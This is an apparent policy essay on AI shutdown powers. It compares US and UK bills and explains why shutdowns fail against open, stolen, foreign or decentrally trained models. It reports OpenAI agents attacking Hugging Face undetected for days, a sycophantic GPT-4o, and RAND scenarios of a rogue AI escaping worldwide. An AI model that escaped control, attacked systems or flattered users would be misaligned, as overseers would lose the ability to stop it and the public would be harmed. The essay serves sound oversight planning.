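The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a shutdown order, no conditions for restarting and no duty to review the order after the five-day petition period. A company could comply fully and repair the fault and still have no legal right to be told when it may resume.

An order under the FRONTIER Act must describe the risk, the repairs that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary must lift the order when the company meets those conditions or the danger has passed. A provisional order and one final order can last a total of 135 days, and any renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The government therefore has to justify keeping a model off, whereas under Lieu's bill the company has to persuade the government to turn it back on.

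The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to check compliance, so the secretary could lift an order because a company says it has made the repairs. Lieu's bill requires the secretary to verify that a model has stopped, but not that it is fit to return. Congress could close both gaps by requiring outside testers to try to reproduce the original failure before the model comes back. The testers should also look for close variants of the failure, because a developer can train a model to pass a known test.

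A secretary who sets conditions on the first day will rarely know the cause of the problem. Even the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack afterwards could not explain all of the agents' behavior. The first order should probably set only general conditions, such as finding the cause and showing that the containment holds, and leave the detailed tests to the final order. An order that also stops internal use needs an exception for a repair team on isolated machines, so that engineers can run the model to find out what went wrong.

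NC12 would require an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data center could resume operations. Because that condition applies to the whole data center, other tenants might have to wait for one developer's repairs while that developer moved its model to another site. It would be fairer and safer to apply the condition to the model, wherever it runs, and let the other tenants resume once the operator had separated them from it.

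### Britain's quarrel over a switch

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled NC12 as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from several parties backed it, but the government did not endorse it. The Commons debated the bill on June 16, and according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs rejected a requirement for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. The bill went to the House of Lords without a shutdown power.

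Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then proposed his own amendment to let the UK switch off dangerous AI systems. ControlAI supported it, and its backers called it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Sobel meanwhile planned a separate AI Security Bill. The government rejected the amendment in September. According to the ThoughtSpot executive, the government's official line was that Britain cannot simply turn AI off. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a repost of a BBC report, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere. The bill was in Grand Committee, where peers don't vote and one objection can stop an amendment, so the government's refusal was enough to defeat it.

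The government's argument is correct about an attacker abroad who uses a model on foreign servers. Blocking British customers would not slow the attacker down, and it would take the same model away from British defenders. The argument is much weaker when the harm comes from use inside Britain. If a model that runs tasks in hundreds of British hospitals started deleting records, stopping it there would protect patients even if the rest of the world kept using it.

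The government seems to accept this in another part of the same bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, dated September 4, contains the government's proposal for "vendor-related directions". A minister could tell an operator of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a product from a supplier anywhere in the world if its use might threaten national security. The minister would have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and consult the operator and the supplier unless that would harm national security. A public notice and an annual report to Parliament would follow, though the minister could leave out secret or commercially sensitive details.

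Applied to an AI model, this would be a shutdown on the customer's side and would not need the developer's cooperation. The model itself would keep running, and shops, schools and private users could still use it unless regulations covered them. The main difficulty is speed, because the minister must first specify the operators in regulations and give them a reasonable period to comply. An urgent procedure lets the regulations take effect at once, but they lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them.

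On October 19 the government tabled another amendment, which deals with AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to establish how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that further regulations will follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" because an energy company or a data center used its model. Both accounts describe a clause mainly about investigation and testing.

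Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one debate, on October 26, as the only real chance to examine it. The objection is serious because the power reaches worldwide, even if a mistaken inspection does less damage than a mistaken shutdown. Some peers wanted a body with technical knowledge to do such work. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* lists three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. An institute with a legal right to examine models could also tell a minister whether a shutdown was justified.

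By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was focusing on an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and four principles that Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during the British presidency in 2027. One is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. To enforce that principle against an unwilling company, somebody would still need the legal power that his government declined to create in September.

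### Government or company?

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to shut down with the companies. They know where their models run and can act without waiting for an official, and no minister could order a shutdown to punish a company over a grudge. But a company loses money and time when it shuts down, and its staff may not understand what they are seeing, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

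The government did no better that summer, because its order against Fable 5 didn't fit the problem it was meant to address. One case on each side is too few to show which kind of mistake is more common, but the two cases suggest that neither companies nor the government should have sole control over shutdowns. A company should be expected to stop first, and an authority should be able to compel it if it doesn't.

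Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Given these views, an official who hesitates before a disaster will suffer more politically than one who shuts down a harmless model, so a bill can't rely on officials' caution to prevent wrongful orders.

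The AI Kill Switch Act gives the secretary broad discretion because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum harm. Read literally, any goal that the developer did not intend is enough. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered people instead of helping them, might have qualified, and most large models probably do something similar every day. The order must still be proportionate, and a court can review it, but a secretary who wanted to hurt a particular company could usually find an incident to cite. Requiring serious harm, actual or threatened, would make that harder and would still allow a shutdown order against any of the agents in the Hugging Face case.

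Political misuse is a practical concern. Anthropic fell out publicly with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on the military use of its models. Whether or not that dispute influenced the June order, a developer in that position has reason to want a judge to check the cabinet's power over it. The FRONTIER Act's high threshold gives some protection. To stop the government from bypassing the act, it would also be the only legal basis for suspending a developer's models because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. That provision would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, though one added sentence could reconcile the two acts. It might not prevent a repeat of the June order, because a secretary could again cite foreign military intelligence instead of catastrophic risk.

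Publicity also restrains misuse. NC12 requires a report to Parliament within seven days that gives the minister's reasons, as well as steps toward a debate in both Houses. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. Congress could add a seven-day deadline without slowing an emergency order.

Some critics reject the whole idea of a kill switch, as the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) does in its title. A switch could cause a disaster if an intruder took it over, or if an order cut off a model that hospitals or power companies depend on. These risks are good reasons for authentication, fallbacks and drills, but weaker reasons against a legal power to order a shutdown. A developer has to be able to stop its model anyway, and an intruder could attack that mechanism whether or not a minister may order its use.

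The ThoughtSpot executive raises a more practical objection, that a large organization may run thousands of models and agents, and stopping them all because one misbehaves would do more damage than the incident. He argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the summer's incidents, which came from misconfigured tests and poor monitoring, and recommends being able to revoke one system's access without affecting the others. His company sells software to such organizations, but the advice is good. It doesn't remove the case for a shutdown order, which is a last resort for when narrower measures have failed or the company won't use them. The agents at Hugging Face were active for days, so a stop that came too late to prevent the break-in could still have shortened it.

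ControlAI's main reply to these critics is that no authority now has a clear power to act. This is largely true in the United States. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can stop a model, but only on a doubtful legal basis. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make sweeping emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. They might well cover an order to close a data center. But the government did not use the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and nobody has prepared to use it on AI. Ministers who say that Britain doesn't need a new power should explain whether they would rely on this one.

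### When governments disagree

An American order would affect customers far beyond the United States, because the company runs its model for the whole world. A Commission order would apply only to the EU market, and a British one could reach only data centers and customers in the UK. Foreign customers of American models therefore depend on decisions in which their governments have no say. Lieu's bill requires the secretary to consult two other American officials and the company to notify its users, but it doesn't require anyone to tell allied governments.

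A British kill switch would protect against a model that does harm, but not against Washington cutting off a model that Britain needs. This is why Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology as well as for emergency powers. Miotti argues for the switch on the grounds that the UK "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug". That is true, but a country that can only turn models off, and can't keep one running, still depends on whoever owns it.

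Governments could also give a company opposite instructions. Suppose Washington orders a developer to stop a model worldwide while Britain, in the middle of a cyberattack, asks for it to stay available to the defenders. The company would almost certainly obey Washington, because its staff and weights are in the United States and disobeying could mean prison. To avoid this conflict, an order could let allied governments nominate a short list of essential users in advance, as Lutnick's letter of June 26 did for selected American organizations. It would also help if governments agreed beforehand how to share the evidence, since an ally can't judge a danger it learns about from a status notice.

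Record-keeping creates a milder conflict. Lieu's bill would require a company under an order to preserve the model's telemetry, which may include European users' conversations. EU privacy law does not accept a foreign statute alone as a legal obligation to keep personal data, so the company would need another justification. This is solvable, but the company's lawyers should work on it before an emergency.

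Too many demands on foreign developers can lead them to delay or withhold new models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. A country that threatens shutdowns on vague grounds may get new models later, or not at all. Clear triggers and a quick appeal should reduce that risk, because developers mostly want to know what would lead to an order and how to get it lifted.

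When each country decides alone, restart dates can differ by years, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. The American regulator lifted its order in November 2020, on condition that airlines installed new software and retrained their pilots. Europe followed two months later, after its own review. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. A country can keep an aircraft it hasn't cleared on the ground, but governments that set different restart dates for the same AI model will find them hard to enforce, because users can often reach a banned model through a server abroad.

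## Copies and training runs that a shutdown cannot reach

A model can keep running after its developer has stopped every copy it controls. It may be on a server abroad, its weights may be public or stolen, or a customer may hold a copy. Developers and volunteers can also spread a training run over so many sites that no single order stops it. SB 1047 left out most of these cases by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Someone can still act in each case, but usually with much less effect.

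| Where the model is | What the developer can do | What a compute provider can do | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Close its own service, warn users, help defenders | Stop hosting the files and selling access | Order hosts and clouds on its territory to drop the model |
| Stolen weights | Work out which version is gone and help others recognize it | Close the thief's account, if it can find it | Investigate, seize servers, impose sanctions |
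| A customer's machines | Refuse to renew the license, demand deletion | Stop the servers, if the customer rents them | Order the customer to stop |
| A foreign developer's service | Nothing, unless the foreign developer cooperates | Drop the model from its own catalog | Block the service at home, negotiate with the other government |
| Training over many sites | Stop the sites it owns | Cut off the machines it rents out | Act on sites and organizers within its borders |

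### Published weights

Running a large open-weight model takes less hardware than its size suggests. The memory needed to hold it is the number of weights times the bytes used for each. Compressing each weight to half a byte usually costs a little quality, and a model of a trillion weights then takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

A server with eight AI chips of 80 GB each has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a 500 GB model and leave 140 GB for requests in progress. Renting it costs $24 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. It draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger, so no utility would notice it.

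The largest open models need more memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 GB, which requires three such servers or one with eight of the newest chips. People who can wait may not need a server, because models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to an August 2025 finding by the research institute Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*).

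Hosting sites such as Hugging Face distribute most open models. If a site deletes a model, nobody can download it from there, but the site cannot reach the copies people already have. Those copies run without anyone's permission. Their owners can upload them elsewhere under other names or share them over peer-to-peer networks, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A site could search for identical files, but it would miss compressed or slightly modified copies.

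In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Software that fetched the model from that address stopped working until its users changed a setting. Volunteers soon put up a copy at a new address, and people who had already downloaded the model still had their copies.

Taking a model off the big platforms would still stop casual misuse. Many people who use open models don't own a suitable server and pay a hosting company for access, and that company can withdraw the model as easily as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But an attacker who planned ahead would have kept a copy.

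The permanence of open weights is also their main attraction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run such models without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and build on them knowing that nobody will change or withdraw them. Some safety research requires access to the weights. A business running an open model on its own server would have kept working normally through the weekend of June 12, when Fable 5 went offline.

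Defenders use these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but he objects to publishing dangerous capabilities, and most open models have few that criminals couldn't already get elsewhere.

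### What the lag does to the value of a shutdown

How much a shutdown achieves depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things as the model that was shut down. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests of ability.

*How far behind are open models*, which compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, suggests that the true gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025. The newsletter cautions that standardized tests use simple setups instead of the harnesses the models were trained with.

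Washington's concern in June was the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In AISI's tests of that ability, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and about seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI warns that it can't tell from its result whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

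Suppose open models catch up L months after a closed model's release, and the government withdraws the closed model t months after release because criminals could misuse it. The withdrawal then keeps that ability from criminals for at most

L − t months

Fable 5 had been out for three days, so almost all of its four-to-seven-month lead over open models remained. Withdrawing a model after eight months on sale would gain nothing if open models had caught up after seven. By then criminals would probably prefer the open model, because it has no classifiers and costs less. AISI estimates that running one of its long simulated attacks costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched.

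Open models may acquire a particular skill sooner or later than an average across many skills suggests. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Shutting down a closed model for having that ability would no longer protect anybody, but delivering the fixes to users faster would.

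The four-month gap matters much less when someone stops a model because of what it is doing, and such a shutdown remains useful however small the gap becomes. When OpenAI stopped its agents in July, it didn't matter whether an open model could have carried out the same attack, because no open model was doing so. The agents also had OpenAI's chips and internal accounts, which a criminal with one rented server doesn't have.

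The gap between closed and open models is best used to prepare for misuse, as AISI suggests. A developer can give defenders early access to a closed model so they can repair the flaws it finds before an open model with the same ability appears. A shutdown that also cuts off those defenders, as the June 12 order did for two weeks, leaves them less time to prepare.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do anything the user of an open model can, often with a more capable model and without safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers.

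A developer's last chance to stop a theft of model weights is while they are being copied out. Copying 500 GB takes a little over an hour at 1 gigabit per second, more than four and a half days at 10 megabits per second, and 46 days at 1 megabit per second. A developer can gain time by limiting all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025. The limit only helps if staff notice the theft before the copy finishes, and it took OpenAI about eight days to notice that its agents had reached Hugging Face.

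Another defense is to make the stolen file useless, for example by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools a coordinated halt would need by how close they are to use. Model weight security gets a middle grade, meaning it still takes significant effort to put into practice. Models that run only on particular hardware get the lowest grade, which is for tools without even a working prototype.

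After a theft, the developer can find out which version was stolen and tell governments and cloud companies what its outputs look like. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill would have helped by requiring security against theft before training began and reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. If a cyberattack can't be traced to a particular model, investigators may not be able to tell a stolen copy from the developer's own service, and might shut down the wrong one.

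The British government's argument against a shutdown power is strongest when weights have been stolen, because closing the developer's service stops defenders from using the model there but doesn't stop the thief. An authority should order a shutdown after a theft only if the developer's own copies are also dangerous.

A state has more options, including search warrants, arrests and server seizures. These work against criminals within its reach, but not against a foreign intelligence service. In a RAND exercise, participants played the US president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Good logs of who has read the weights therefore help prepare for diplomacy as well as police work.

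### Copies that customers hold

Renewable licenses for models on customers' own machines work only as long as the customer doesn't tamper with the license check. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. Watermarks may deter future leaks, but they can't recover a file that has already leaked.

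The developer can stop a model more easily when a customer still has the only copy. The contract can require the customer to shut the model down on request, delete it and let an auditor check. If the customer rents its machines, the cloud company can stop them, and the contract should authorize this in advance. A government can also order the customer to shut the model down. This is quicker than finding a thief, because the developer knows who the customer is and where to find them.

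Developers can also choose how many such copies exist. Each bank or ministry that receives the full weights is another site to secure and another organization to contact in an emergency. A customer that mainly wants privacy may be satisfied with a separate server operated by the developer, which can then still shut the model down itself.

### Models run abroad

American orders can affect models running abroad because American companies run many of the world's clouds, but an order like the one in June would have no effect on a model that a Chinese company runs in China.

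In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot over the company's handling of personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek kept serving the rest of the world, and Italians who could reach a foreign server could still use the chatbot. The weights of the R1 model behind it were public, so any company could offer the same model to Italians from its own servers. This was acceptable for a privacy complaint, since personal data no longer had to go to DeepSeek, but the block would have failed if the model itself had been dangerous.

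A national block still helps against dangers from ordinary use, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because most customers won't bother to get around it. Licenses built into chips could in principle stop a foreign server, but nobody has made such a chip.

### How a run can be spread over the internet

During ordinary training, each group of chips uses its own share of the data to compute corrections to the weights, called gradients. The groups then exchange their gradients, apply the same combined update and start the next step together. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, this method assumes fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware that belongs to one operator. These assumptions hold inside a data center but almost nowhere else.

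Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how badly they fail over a home connection, which typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. The example is a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights and about 235,000 training steps. At each step, every participant sends and receives one 32-bit number per weight:

235,000 × 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 5,300 years

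Researchers have reduced this communication mainly by having participants synchronize rarely. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The participants then combine their changes, and everyone continues from the result. This isn't equivalent to synchronizing at every step, because the copies drift apart between exchanges, but the loss of quality was small in the researchers' tests. Participants can also send less precise numbers, or only the largest changes, and save the remainder for later.

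| Method | Time spent sending data |
|---|---|
| Exchange everything after every step | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 11 years |
| Also send 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | 16 months |
| Also send only a quarter of the numbers | 4 months |

The table multiplies the savings together, but nobody has shown that they all work at once on a model of that size. The methods behind them also need more computing as the number of participants grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and that 10,000 participants would need roughly six times as much computing as a single data center for the same result.

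Other designs split the model itself, so no participant needs enough memory to hold all of it. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines, because most of the work is models attempting tasks, which a machine can do with weights that are a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights.

### How large these runs have become

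Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights. Its participants worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The largest model trained this way by March 2026 had 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its training over ordinary internet links, on a network anyone could join without approval, and reports results competitive with those of older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers.

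Decentralized training runs are small compared with frontier training. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations, around a thousandth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The network that trained Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that speed, it would take three and a half years to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, while one of the largest data centers would take about four days.

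Training runs conducted over the internet use less computation than frontier runs, but they have grown about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up after five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4.

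These networks may become more important than their total computing power suggests, because good open models take far less computing to train than frontier ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The network behind Covenant-72B could perform that many in about 75 days. The resulting model would surely be worse, because the network would synchronize rarely and the people running it would lack much of Moonshot's data and experience. But laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover the training run.

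### Stopping a run that has no single site

Large companies also want to train across several sites, mainly because getting enough electricity in one place is hard. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats these companies' runs separately from those of volunteers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, but predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first.

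A company that owns all twelve sites can stop such a run, but it needs a working stop command at each one. Cutting the links between sites is not enough, because sites that synchronize rarely can keep training alone until the next exchange, and the software may be designed to continue without the missing sites after that. In an ordinary cluster, the whole run stalls when one group of chips drops out. Each site also has a full copy of the weights. A utility or state that shuts down the one site on its territory would slow the run by about a twelfth.

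When volunteers train a model together, the organizers can close the service that coordinates the work and stop paying rewards. A state can order the organizers to do this if it can find them. The participants are much harder to reach, and if they all hold a full copy of the model, any of them can restart the run from the last exchange with whoever is willing to join. Runs that split the model among participants would be easier to stop, since a group that wanted to continue would first have to collect all the parts.

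For now, the best protection against a dangerous volunteer training run is that volunteers can't train a frontier model. Organizers also have to advertise to find participants, so a government can learn about a large run while it is under way. It could then ask for the same tests it would ask of a company.

### Deciding before publication

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the developer has to make its shutdown decision before publishing them. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting open release or giving access only to selected users, but there are commercial and political obstacles.

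Staged release gives a developer more time in which it can still withdraw a model. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November while it watched for misuse and found little. A developer today could first offer a model only through its own service, fix or withdraw it if needed, and publish the weights some months later. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July and scheduled the release of its weights for about two weeks later. AISI planned to test the model once the weights were public, which is too late to influence the decision to release them. Testers would need access during those two weeks, and probably for longer.

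Testers have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and train the model further for a harmful purpose. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such modifications. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after a delay for more safety work, it trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that the result still fell short of the "High" level in its own safety policy.

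OpenAI also found that the model added little to what existing open models could already do in biology. Comparing a model with existing open ones is a reasonable test for a single release, because withholding it protects nobody if people can already download an equivalent. But if every release is judged this way, the test allows many small increases in capability that add up to a large one. A fixed limit on what any open model may be able to do would prevent that, but somebody has to set it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apply to certain closed models and so far reportedly leave out open models, the only ones for which a review before release is the last chance to act.

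A developer that delays an open release gives up some of the benefits, and its competitors may publish anyway. A delay of a few months still seems worthwhile for a model at the frontier of a dangerous skill. The great majority of open models trail well behind that frontier, so there is little reason to delay them.

### Cutoff by compute providers

Thieves and criminals without their own servers have to rent them, so compute providers can cut off their access. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks at cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms. An AI system that had escaped control might use payment services and job platforms to earn money and rent more machines.

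Identity checks work best for large training runs, because few customers rent 100,000 chips and a provider can know them all. Running a copy of a trillion-weight model takes eight chips. A provider may have thousands of customers of that size, most of whom will be doing ordinary work, and it can't easily see which model each one runs without inspecting their private data.

The provider will usually need a tip. If a company under attack reports the attack's source address, the provider can look up the account, confirm the problem and shut down the server within hours. The attacker can open another account elsewhere, but strict identity checks make this slower and leave a record. Hackers also use other people's accounts and machines, which identity checks don't catch because the account's owner is genuine.

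A useful agreement among the large providers would therefore focus more on responding quickly than on surveillance. They could name contacts who answer at any hour, warn each other about accounts they have closed, and agree to stop hosting any model that an authority has listed as too dangerous. These measures would not affect machines that people own themselves.

### Agreements between states

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superhuman AI, describe what governments would need for a coordinated halt. They distinguish the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference and the further training of existing models. If governments agree before anybody has trained a dangerous model, restricting large training runs may be enough. Once such a model exists, they also have to control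 who runs it.

The paper's "Last-minute Wake-up" plan assumes that leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. They would first respond to the emergency and then monitor AI chips around the world, either switching them off or permitting only approved work. Ideally, they would leave home computers alone, but that may not be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. The paper gives the monitoring of consumer hardware its lowest grade for readiness. Publishing a dangerous model could therefore extend an agreement about a few hundred data centers to everyone's computers.

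Another plan is to pause the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and rival states could easily check that these had stopped. The pause would limit how many copies anyone could run in the future, but existing chips would keep working, so it suits a slow danger better than an emergency.

Several tools for data centers are ready. The paper gives its highest grade to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and monitoring them continuously, and its lowest to controls built into the chips. It calls these grades preliminary, and its writers have a cause to promote, but the pattern is believable. Governments could start registering large data centers now, which would also help with any national shutdown order. The paper warns that tracking will get harder the longer they wait.

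An agreement without China would do little about open models. The open models that AISI tested this year came from Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Moonshot and Alibaba are close competitors. If only American and European developers held back, the lag of four to seven months would hardly change. Neither of the American shutdown bills covers a copy of an open model that somebody runs on a private server.

Governments that can't agree on a halt could still agree to test the strongest open models before release, tell each other when somebody steals a frontier model, and pass on requests to shut down a particular server. Police already cooperate this way against ransomware, though slowly and with many gaps.

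### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous AI system had copied itself around the world, none of these measures would stop it in time, and the remaining options are extreme. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three that the United States might try alone and at short notice. He considers them only for an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of large numbers of people, not for a case such as a criminal with a stolen model.

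One option is to cut off the whole internet. Officials could make the largest network operators withdraw the routes they announce, as Egypt's operators did in 2011. But the US government would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Officials could instead disable the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

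Unplugging the internet's cables would be more thorough. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchanges, and about 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain. Any such shutdown would cost people banking, emergency services and control of much infrastructure. The AI would still be running on every machine it had reached, and the people trying to remove it would have to organize without the internet.

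Another option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings, perhaps especially data centers, shield the equipment inside them, so the pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers running the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and respond. Vermeer judges that this may not be a viable option.

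He also considers using other AI programs, either to occupy the computing power the AI needs or to find and delete its copies. These would do less damage than the other two options, and he thinks they are more likely to work. They don't exist yet, though, and a program strong enough to defeat the AI might itself escape control.

Even shutting down the internet would leave the copies running, so Thinh Nguyen's view that only this would guarantee a stop seems too optimistic. Vermeer, who called disconnecting a single data center trivially easy, concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing the spread matters most. He also recommends that governments plan together before a crisis. Each could then act quickly on the networks and data centers in its own territory, which would do less damage than one country trying to act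 worldwide.
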